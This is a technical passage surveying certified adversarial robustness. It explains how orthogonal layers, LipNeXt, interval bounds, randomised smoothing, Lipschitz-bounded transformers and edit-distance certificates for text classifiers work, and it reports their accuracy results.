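$$\Phi(\theta)=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1},\qquad A=\theta-\theta^\top$$

For example, take

$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.9\\0.4&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal of θ cancels, and only the difference between 0.9 and 0.4 remains. The formula then gives

$$\Phi(\theta)=\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

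Each column has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the columns are at right angles. The result is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Other values of θ give other rotations, but none gives a half turn or a reflection. In general, the Cayley map can't produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some vector.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because each one acts as a huge matrix on the whole image. A Fourier transform splits this matrix into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, and applying the Cayley map to each small matrix makes the convolution orthogonal. Every layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training.

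BRONet, which Bo-Han Lai and colleagues published in 2025, also works with frequencies but uses a different map:

$$\Phi(\theta)=I-2\,\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$$

This matrix is a reflection that reverses the part of the input in the span of θ's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. θ has to have fewer columns than rows, since a square invertible θ would always give −I.

Any reparameterisation requires computing Φ and its gradient at every training step. The alternative is to start with orthogonal matrices and change the optimiser so that every update keeps them orthogonal. An ordinary update subtracts a multiple of the gradient, which generally destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt instead optimises along the orthogonal matrices, keeping only the part of the gradient that corresponds to a rotation and applying that rotation to the weights.

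### Activations that preserve length

A network also needs nonlinear steps between its matrices. ReLU never increases distances, so it satisfies the constraint, but it loses part of the signal by discarding negative values. If each ReLU halved the squared distance between two inputs, about 3% of the original distance would remain after ten layers.

The absolute value function |x| is a simple example of how constraining each layer limits a ReLU network. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and an unconstrained network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If each layer must also have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the first layer can't output the vector (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x, so it has to output (x/√2, −x/√2) instead. The last layer has to scale its sum by 1/√2 for the same reason, so the network computes |x|/2, which has half the slope and therefore half the margin.

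Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, solved this with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the vector's length. In the example, sorting x/√2 and −x/√2 puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|.

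Anil and colleagues proved that constrained networks with GroupSort activations can approximate any function that meets the Lipschitz condition. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof defines distance as the largest change in any coordinate and doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean distance.

ReLU works better in a residual block. The function x − 2 × ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, even though adding the bounds of its two parts would give 3. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that residual ReLU networks of this kind can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region. The result covers only a single output, and nobody has extended it to several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

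LipNeXt uses an activation called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. This takes less computation than sorting. Sorting a pair of values is the same as rotating the pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back, so a network with orthogonal matrices loses no expressive power by switching to β-Abs. The share of channels matters little. Taking absolute values in three quarters of them gave 73.2% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, compared with 72.7% for sorting in pairs.

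### How LipNeXt works

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to an orthogonal weight matrix W, and η the learning rate. In its basic form, the update along the orthogonal matrices is

$$W_{\text{new}}=W\exp(-\eta A),\qquad A=\tfrac12\big(W^\top G-G^\top W\big)$$

Transposing A reverses its sign, so the transpose of exp(−ηA) is exp(ηA), which is also its inverse. The exponential is therefore orthogonal, and so is its product with W. LipNeXt combines this update with Adam, a standard optimiser that smooths and rescales the gradients.

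The exponential of a matrix B is an infinite sum:

$$\exp(B)=I+B+\tfrac12B^2+\tfrac16B^3+\cdots$$

Calculating the exponential accurately for every layer at every step would take too long. But large networks train with small learning rates, so B is usually small and the later terms of the series hardly matter. LipNeXt stops after B² if the Frobenius norm of B is below 0.05, after B³ if it is below 0.25 and after B⁴ if it is below 1. It calculates the full exponential only when the norm is larger.

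According to Hu and colleagues, the extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update. For a d × d matrix, these take about 10d³ operations, while training the layer on one image position takes about 6d². With d = 4,096 and 65,536 image positions in a batch, the extra work adds about 10% to the layer's training computation. This percentage falls as the batch grows because the program updates each matrix only once per batch.

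Stopping the sum early makes each step slightly inexact. For a rotation in two dimensions, a step at the 0.05 limit lengthens vectors by about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate rather than cancel, so a million such steps would lengthen vectors by about 20%. LipNeXt therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. At regular intervals, it also returns to an earlier set of weights and applies only half of the rotation accumulated since then, which stabilizes training. Removing either measure lowered certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just under one percentage point.

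The orthogonal matrices mix the channels at one position in the image, but a classifier also has to combine information from different positions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour does not preserve distances, because it turns alternating stripes of +1 and −1 into zeros.

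LipNeXt therefore moves channels instead of convolving them. In each layer, a sixteenth of the channels move one position left, a sixteenth right, a sixteenth up and a sixteenth down. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so nothing disappears. The whole layer is

$$Z=\sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X+p))+b\big)$$

X is the layer's input, S is the shift, and R and M are orthogonal matrices. R mixes the channels before the shift and its transpose undoes the mixing afterwards, so that the shift doesn't always move the same information. The activation σ is β-Abs, and b is a bias. The learned values p encode each position's location in the image. Adding p or b doesn't change distances. Over many layers, the network combines information from distant parts of the image.

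Without the shift, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all channels gave 67.4%, possibly because the network then loses information about position.

The loss is based on Lipschitz-margin training. It raises the logits of rival classes by an amount that depends on which rival is close, so that training focuses on the classes most likely to overtake the correct one. During training, the loss requires a radius of up to 1.5 times the one used in the test.

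### Accuracy and certificates

The CIFAR-10 results below give clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy at three Euclidean radii. M stands for million.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
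| BRONet layers | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At equal size, LipNeXt is only slightly better than BRONet at the smallest radius. Training on generated images helped more than the new architecture, raising the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy by six points at 36/255 and nearly twelve at 108/255. Without these images, enlarging LipNeXt raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues identify as robust overfitting.

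On ImageNet they trained separate networks for two radii. The other comparison is LiResNet, an older design that penalises the product of the layer bounds. B stands for billion, and the times are for eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Clean / certified, trained for 36/255 | Clean / certified, trained for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51M | no | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
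| BRONet, 86M | no | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, 86M | yes | – | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt, 1B | no | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2B | no | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images. The lead shrinks to half a point when only BRONet uses them, even though LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters. BRONet gained about three points from the extra images, and LipNeXt might gain too, but Hu and colleagues don't report an ImageNet run of LipNeXt with generated images. At radius 1, LipNeXt's improvement is larger, about eight points over LiResNet.

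The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network takes only 1.7 times as long per epoch as BRONet. Part of this efficiency comes from training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that GPUs process quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflows in that format and needs 32-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which current software handles less efficiently. Hu and colleagues don't give the time for an unconstrained network of the same size, so the table doesn't show how much time the constraint adds.

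Low precision also affects the guarantee, because the proof assumes exactly orthogonal matrices and a matrix stored in 16 bits is only approximately orthogonal. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1%, the network's true Lipschitz constant could be about 1.03 instead of 1, and the certified radii about 3% too large. Brau and colleagues warn that the certificate's validity depends on the arithmetic of the whole program.

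Hu and colleagues quadrupled the width of a 32-layer network, which multiplies its parameters by sixteen. In tests on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, certified robust accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, or a little under two points per doubling of the parameters. Increasing the depth beyond 64 layers brought no further gain.

Clean accuracy remains far below that of ordinary classifiers. ResNet-50, a 2015 network with about 26 million parameters, classifies about 76% of ImageNet test images correctly. The largest LipNeXt gets 57% at the smaller radius and 41% at the larger. The gap is much narrower on CIFAR-10, where the best LipNeXt gets 92.7% and the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues gets 95.2%.

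The certified changes are also tiny. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Spread evenly over them, a Euclidean change of 36/255 alters each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step, and a change of length 1 alters each by about two thirds of a step. The one-step adversarial training of Wong and colleagues reached 60.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 43.4% when the attack could change every value by two full steps. Such changes can be more than twenty times as long as 36/255. Adversarial training therefore appears to protect against much larger changes, but the 43.4% was measured only by running attacks, while LipNeXt's 41.2% is proven.

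### Interval bounds and randomised smoothing

Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values that each unit in the network could take under any allowed change to the image. If each pixel may change by ε, a pixel with value x starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. A linear layer with weights W multiplies the interval centres by W and the half-widths by the absolute values of W's entries, and ReLU applies to both ends of each interval. If the correct class's lowest possible logit exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class, the prediction provably cannot change. The method suits limits on individual pixels, which Euclidean methods handle badly. Carrying two numbers per unit doubles the computation of a training step, or triples it if training also uses the clean image. However, the calculation ignores dependencies between units. If two units both equal x, and x lies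 between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the calculation allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the bounds are useful only if training keeps the errors small, which restricts what the network can learn.

Randomised smoothing takes a base network's majority vote over copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. If the network assigns a noisy copy to the top class with probability p_A and to the runner-up with probability p_B, the vote does not change within a Euclidean radius of (s/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)), where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With s = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The base network can have any architecture, since Brau and colleagues show that the noise itself creates a Lipschitz bound of 1/s on the probabilities after Ψ⁻¹ is applied. However,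 the network must classify noisy images well, which usually means training on them. Because the probabilities are estimated by sampling, a certificate may be wrong, typically with a probability below 0.1%. LipNeXt needs a single forward pass per image, whereas randomised smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands, according to Hu and colleagues. The provable radius grows slowly with the number of samples. With s = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, it is at most about 1.2 if all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, and 1.9 if all of 100,000 do.

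### Whether the loss of accuracy is inherent

Louis Béthune and colleagues argued in *Pay Attention to Your Loss* (2022) that Lipschitz-constrained networks are not inherently less accurate. With two classes, any classifier can be replaced by a score whose size is the input's distance to the decision boundary and whose sign gives the original prediction. Moving the input changes this score by at most the distance moved, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Every accurate two-class classifier therefore has an equally accurate counterpart that meets the constraint, although its margins may be tiny.

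The loss function affects how much accuracy is lost in exchange for larger margins. Suppose a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 classifies an image correctly with an output margin of 0.3. The certified radius is 0.21, well above 36/255 (about 0.14). But with two classes, ordinary cross-entropy turns that margin into a probability of only 57%, so training continues to enlarge it. The gradients from many images that are already safe then compete with those from images that are still misclassified. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.05 before calculating the loss raises the probability to 99.8%, and training concentrates on the errors. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

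Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, blame the constraint more directly, arguing that too low a Lipschitz constant makes the decision boundary too smooth to fit the data. On two interlocking crescents of points, an earlier margin loss produced an almost straight boundary when they set the required margin too large. Their loss divides the logits by the Lipschitz bound and sets the scale of the probabilities from the required margin. A network trained with it classified every point correctly and robustly at the true margin, and on CIFAR-100 the loss improved on the best certified accuracy of the time.

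These results conflict less than they seem to. Rescaling the logits changes the Lipschitz constant but not the decision boundary, so a low constant makes the boundary too smooth only when combined with a loss designed for logits on a fixed scale. Losch and colleagues changed that scale, and lowering the temperature does the same.

A better loss does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which Prach and Lampert attributed to the shortage of training data. They also found that after long training a plain fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, so a better architecture alone may not help much. Their own architecture had reached either 93.2% clean or 61.7% certified accuracy, but not both. LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy with generated images, which supports their explanation. However, LipNeXt is also a very large network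 for CIFAR-10, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

Results on ImageNet are less encouraging. With the same architecture, size and data, raising the target radius from 36/255 to 1 lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 16 points. People recognise photographs despite changes of either size, so the task itself doesn't force such a loss. But no one has yet trained a provably robust ImageNet classifier that comes close to the accuracy of ordinary ones, and making LipNeXt larger improves it too slowly to close the gap soon.

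## Lipschitz-constrained transformers and text classifiers

Language models are transformers, and the standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant. In 2025 researchers modified the architecture and trained a transformer with a proven Lipschitz bound of 10. It predicted text much worse than an ordinary model of similar size, and the bound was still far too large to certify that replacing one word leaves a prediction unchanged. Methods that count edits instead of measuring distances between vectors have been more successful at certifying predictions on text, but only for classifiers and a few edits.

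### Why a standard transformer has no finite bound

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through two kinds of block in alternation. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each vector separately. An attention block combines information from different tokens. It multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, and its output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

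$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here d is the number of components in a query. The dot products are called scores.

Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product attention is not globally Lipschitz. A small example shows why. Suppose each token is a single number, the query, key and value matrices all equal 1, and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the average of the tokens, 0. If the first token changes from 0 to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and its output rises to 5.8, 58 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 100 and −100 instead, a change of 0.01 moves the output by more than 57, over 5,000 times the change in the input. The slope depends on the variance of the other tokens, which has no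 upper limit.

Ordinary transformers use layer normalisation to keep token vectors from growing. It rescales each vector to a standard size, which can greatly magnify small differences between vectors near zero. Two perpendicular vectors of length 0.001 are 0.0014 apart, but after rescaling to length 1 they are 1.4 apart. Programs usually limit this effect by adding a small constant to the variance before dividing by its square root, but with a constant of 10⁻⁶, one normalisation can still stretch distances a thousandfold.

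Residual connections also raise the Lipschitz bound, as they do in image classifiers. They turn x into x + g(x), where g is the block, so a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double the bound. If each block has a constant of 1, a small language model with 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks has a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

### A transformer with a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed these obstacles one at a time. For the residual connections they used a design by Tim Large and colleagues that takes a weighted average instead of a sum:

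$$x\ \longmapsto\ \frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,g(x)$$

N is the number of residual connections, 24 in the larger model. If g has a Lipschitz bound of B, this step multiplies the network's bound by 1 + (B − 1)/N. With B = 1 the network's bound doesn't grow at any depth, and with B = 2 all 24 steps together multiply it by only 2.7.

For attention, they divided the scores by d instead of √d. They measured vectors by RMS length, the square root of the average squared component, so a vector of d ones has an RMS length of 1. Two random vectors of that length have a dot product of around √d, which is why the original transformer divides by √d. But two parallel ones have a dot product of d. Dividing by d keeps every score between −1 and 1, and the attention step then has a Lipschitz bound of

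$$\max\big(1,\ \lVert v\rVert\,\max(\lVert q\rVert,\lVert k\rVert)\big)$$

where each length is the largest over all tokens. If none exceeds 1, the bound is 1. The same input feeds the queries, keys and values, so the team also multiplied the attention output by 1/3.

However, the constraint makes attention less selective. With scores between −1 and 1, no token can get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the most relevant one can receive at most 0.7% of the total weight, whereas ordinary attention can put nearly all its weight on one token. This may explain part of the constrained model's loss of accuracy.

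The team removed layer normalisation and capped the RMS length of the input token vectors at 1. They also divided GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, by its maximum slope, 1.1289. This left only the weight matrices to constrain.

### Limiting the weights with Muon

Limiting a weight matrix's spectral norm during training is difficult because an update can increase the norm by an unknown amount. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by fixing the approximate size of each update in advance. It keeps the singular directions of the gradient matrix, sets all the singular values to about 1, and multiplies the result by the learning rate η, so every update has a spectral norm of about η.

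With such updates, even ordinary weight decay imposes a strict limit. Weight decay shrinks the matrix by a factor of 1 − λη at each step, and the update can then raise its norm s by at most η. Growth stops when the two effects cancel:

$$s=s(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad s=\frac1\lambda$$

With λ = 0.1, a matrix whose norm starts below 10 can never have a norm above 10. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't control the norm of its updates.

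Newhouse and colleagues also designed a more selective method, the spectral soft cap, which reduces large singular values and hardly touches small ones. After each update it applies two steps:

$$W_1=W-\alpha\,WW^\top W,\qquad W_2=W_1+\alpha\,W_1W_1^\top W_1$$

These change each singular value s to s₁ = s − αs³ and then to s₁ + αs₁³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 falls by less than 0.000001. The program chooses α at each step so that the cap exactly offsets the largest growth the update could cause. The cap takes only a few matrix multiplications per update and doesn't require calculating the singular values.

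In 2,400 runs with small networks, Muon gave lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. The soft cap did about as well as spectral normalisation, or slightly better. The two most important runs below, with bounds of 10 and 10²⁶⁴, used spectral normalisation. Its approximate calculation let the matrices exceed their limits by around 10%, so a valid bound has to use the norms of the final weights rather than the intended limits.

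### What the constraint cost

Newhouse and colleagues first tested a two-million-parameter transformer that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it predicted 60% of characters correctly and reached a loss of 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a well-known public baseline. The baseline was a larger model trained for more steps with AdamW, but they caution that it may not have been carefully tuned. The lowest loss in their search was 1.20, with a bound of about 6.

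The second, much harder test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 on internet text as fast as possible. The team added their constraints to a record-setting program that had taken three minutes on eight H100 GPUs, and trained a model with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly, and the last column gives the largest activation in the network across 393,000 tokens.

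| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.13 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
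| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.58 | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

A loss of 5.05 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Relaxing the limits restored the accuracy but made the bound too large to have any practical meaning. Even then, the model needed four times as many tokens as the speedrun baseline. That multiple would be different against Andrej Karpathy's older reproduction of GPT-2, which took 8.9 billion tokens to reach the same loss.

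LipsFormer, which Xianbiao Qi and colleagues designed for image recognition in 2023, also changes the architecture, but it doesn't limit the weights during training. Its official code leaves out the small constant in one normalisation step, which may rule out a finite Lipschitz bound. Newhouse and colleagues set the constant to 10⁻⁶ and calculated a bound of 10¹³⁰ from the trained weights.

The published rules also explain how a bound can reach a size like 10²⁶⁴. If every matrix can have a norm of up to 16, an attention block's output can be 16 × 16/3, or about 85, times as long as its input, and an MLP block's output about 227 times. After averaging, one pair of blocks can lengthen the token vectors by a factor of about 47. By the last attention block, the vectors can be longer than 10¹⁸, and the attention bound grows with the square of that length. Multiplied over twelve attention blocks,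 this growth alone contributes more than 200 of the 264 orders of magnitude. With a norm limit of 1, the vectors cannot grow, so the bound stays small.

### What the bound certifies

To turn the bound into a certificate, one has to allow for the way it measures the output. It limits the RMS length of the change in the logits. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the Euclidean length of that change can be √50,000, or about 224, times as large. With an output margin of M, the certificate is then

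$$\text{certified radius}=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\times224\times L}$$

where the radius is the RMS distance by which every token vector may move at once. Suppose the top token leads by M = 5, which makes it about 150 times as likely as the runner-up. With L = 10, the certified radius is 0.0016. Replacing a token of RMS length 1 with an unrelated one moves its vector by about 1.4, nearly 900 times as far.

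This calculation is pessimistic because it lets the whole permitted change fall on two of the 50,000 logits. Using the final layer's actual weights for the two competing tokens might enlarge the radius about eightfold in a model of GPT-2's usual width, but the radius would still be only about a hundredth of a typical token replacement. The Shakespeare model does better because its vocabulary has only 65 characters. With a bound of 2 and the same margin of 5, its radius is 0.22, about a sixth of a typical replacement.

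For the model that matched the baseline, the radius is 1.6 × 10⁻²⁶⁶. The bound is vacuous because adding a radius that small to a number near 1 doesn't change the number, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

The true Lipschitz constant is probably much smaller than 10²⁶⁴. The bound allows for vectors with norms above 10¹⁸, but the largest activation measured on ordinary text was 160. Because the weight norms multiply as well, using 160 instead of the theoretical maximum in the calculation above still gives more than 10¹⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful. Even that figure would hold only while the activations stayed that small, and an attacker would look for text that makes them larger.

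Newhouse and colleagues also did not measure whether the constrained language models resist attacks. They tested robustness on small CIFAR-10 image classifiers. Two networks had clean accuracies of about 45%, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew. This agrees with the earlier results for images but gives no evidence about language.

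### Norm limits for stable training

Training stability is another reason to limit weights in large models. During a long pretraining run, attention scores can grow until the loss suddenly rises or training fails. The usual remedies normalise the queries and keys or squash the logits. When Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and the other stabilisers, training ran normally with weight limits but diverged without them.

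Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a related method for Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion parameters. Its optimiser, MuonClip, is Muon with an added limit on the query and key weights, which stops the attention scores from exploding. Norm control is therefore practical at a very large scale, but this version was not designed to certify anything. Keeping scores moderate on the training text doesn't limit them on every possible input, and a Lipschitz bound also depends on all the other matrices and on the normalisation layers. Weight decay of 0.1 under Muon already limits each matrix to a norm of 10, but even the runs with a limit of 8 had bounds above 10¹⁰⁰.

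### What a constrained transformer could represent

The low accuracy at a bound of 10 might come from this architecture and not from the constraint itself. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed a different attention layer and proved that transformers built from it can represent a wide class of functions. For a token x in a context of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the layer computes

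$$x\ \longmapsto\ x-\eta\sum_j w_j\,A y_j,\qquad w_j\ \propto\ \exp(x\cdot A y_j)$$

with a single learned matrix A and a step size η. If the context stays fixed, the slope of the sum is the variance of the vectors Ay_j, the quantity that has no limit in ordinary attention. When none of these vectors is longer than R, the variance is at most R², and a step size of no more than 2/R² keeps the slope of the whole layer between −1 and 1. With tokens at 0, 10 and −10 and A = 1, the largest allowed step is 0.02. The variance at x = 0 is about 67, so the slope is 1 − 0.02 × 67, or about −0.3.

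According to the theorem, such transformers can approximate any function with one output that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the token x and a fixed constant C in the context, for contexts of any length, as long as all tokens lie in a bounded region. The theorem is still limited to one output, like the earlier one for residual networks, and it doesn't guarantee that training would find the right weights.

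The constant C may also have to be large. Furuya and colleagues measure the change in a context by the average distance its tokens have to move. Moving one token out of 1,000 by a distance of 1 changes the context by 0.001. If that token is the word "not" and moving it should change the output by 1, C must be at least 1,000. If C were small, changing most single words in a long text could barely affect the transformer's output.

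### Why vector distance does not suit text

A certificate covers none of the changes an attacker can make by typing text if its radius is smaller than the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other token's embedding.

A larger radius would cause a different problem. The bounds of Newhouse and colleagues measure a change to a text by the largest change at any one position, so replacing every token counts as no larger a change than replacing only the one that moves farthest. A certificate that covered every possible replacement of a single token would therefore cover every text of the same length, and the model would have to give them all the same answer. The model could remain useful only if the certificate were limited to replacements with nearby vectors, such as some synonyms.

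Summing the changes over all positions would distinguish one replacement from many, but not an insertion from a rewrite. Adding a word at the beginning of a text shifts every later token by one place, so almost every position differs from the original.

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. An inserted character counts as one edit, so "cat" and "cart" are one edit apart, although they differ at two positions when aligned from the left.

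### Certificates against character edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates Lipschitz bounds in terms of this distance. Because the network turns characters into vectors, the paper uses the ERP distance, which works for both. ERP lines up two sequences of vectors, with zero vectors inserted as gaps where useful, to make a total as small as possible. Each pair of matched vectors adds the distance between them to the total, and each vector matched with a gap adds its length.

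Their method, LipsLev, applies to a classifier that reads a text character by character, passes the character vectors through one or more convolutions and adds up the results over all positions. The bound on the output margin between classes y and z is a product of one factor per layer:

$$G=\lVert w_y-w_z\rVert\times\prod_l M(K^{(l)})\times M(E),\qquad \text{certified edits}=\Big\lfloor\frac{\text{output margin}}{G}\Big\rfloor$$

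M(E) is the largest distance that one edit can move the sequence of character vectors, either by inserting the longest vector or by replacing one of the two vectors that are farthest apart with the other. A convolution reads a window of several characters, so changing one character affects several outputs. M(K) is the sum of the largest effects on each of those outputs. The first factor is the distance between the final layer's weights for the two classes. The brackets mean rounding down, because the number of edits must be whole.

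LipsLev divides each layer's output by its factor during training, so that G is at most 1. The classifier then needs an output margin of 1 to be certified against one edit and 2 for two edits. The main experiments used a single convolution with windows of 5 or 10 characters. The classifiers label the topic of news items in AG-News, whether film reviews are positive in SST-2 and IMDB, and whether articles are unreliable in Fake-News. The table gives results for the version of each classifier that did best at two edits. It lists accuracy under Charmer, a strong character-level attack, followed by certified accuracy.

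| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One edit: attacked / certified | Two edits: attacked / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.2% / 38.8% | 46.5% / 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.3% / 18.7% | 26.1% / 1.8% |
| IMDB | 69.6% | 61.2% / 28.7% | 52.2% / 6.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% / 91.3% | 79.3% / 75.3% |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles because the comparison methods were so slow. One of them tried every possible edit. On AG-News, a single edit gives up to 85,686 variants of one text, and two edits would give billions. For single edits, this exhaustive search found nearly the same accuracy as the attack, so most of the gap between the attacked and certified figures exists because the bound is loose. LipsLev took less than 0.02 seconds per text, while the exhaustive search took between 2 seconds and 20 minutes.

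Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that longer texts were easier to certify. On SST-2, the certified sentences averaged 127 characters and the others averaged 98. One character matters less in a long text, and a classifier that adds up evidence over all positions can build a larger margin on a long text.

The constraint removed most of the classifiers' accuracy gain over always giving the more common answer, which would score 55.7% on a validation set from SST-2. The same architecture reached 86% to 89% without the constraint and 63% to 67% with it. When the team penalised the Lipschitz bound instead of fixing it, a weak penalty gave accurate classifiers with almost no certified predictions. The strongest penalty gave one version a certified accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 7.3% for LipsLev, but only because its output barely changed with the input.

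Adding more convolutions lowered both clean and certified accuracy, so the method doesn't yet benefit from depth. Extending it to transformers would also require a bound for the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens before the network processes it. This is because changing one character can replace a common token with several rare ones.

### Certificates against word edits

Randomised smoothing also works with an ordinary transformer. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes most of the words in a text at random, classifies what is left and takes a vote over many such samples. The classifier is RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on texts with words missing. Each certificate guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the prediction will stay the same if up to a certain number of words are inserted, deleted or replaced.

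| Dataset | Average length | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 words | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| IMDB | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam-assassin | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 words | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

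These classifiers are much more accurate than those of LipsLev, and changing one word can change many characters. But each certified prediction takes 5,000 passes through the network, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate the radius. The loss of accuracy can be small because evidence for a topic or for spam is usually spread over the whole text. The largest loss was on IMDB, where Huang and colleagues suggest that a single word such as "not" is more likely to decide the label.

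The share of deleted words also sets a ceiling on the radius. If the method deletes each word with probability p, and the voting shares of the top class and the runner-up are μ₁ and μ₂, then

$$\text{certified radius}=\Big\lfloor\log_p\Big(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\Big)\Big\rfloor$$

Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only log_p(1/2), where p is the fraction of words deleted. With 90% of words deleted, this rounds down to 6 words, so the median radii for spam and unreliable news were already at the maximum. A radius of 50 words would require deleting about 98.6% of the text, which would leave the classifier about three words of an average film review.

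### Why a few edits do not cover a rewritten prompt

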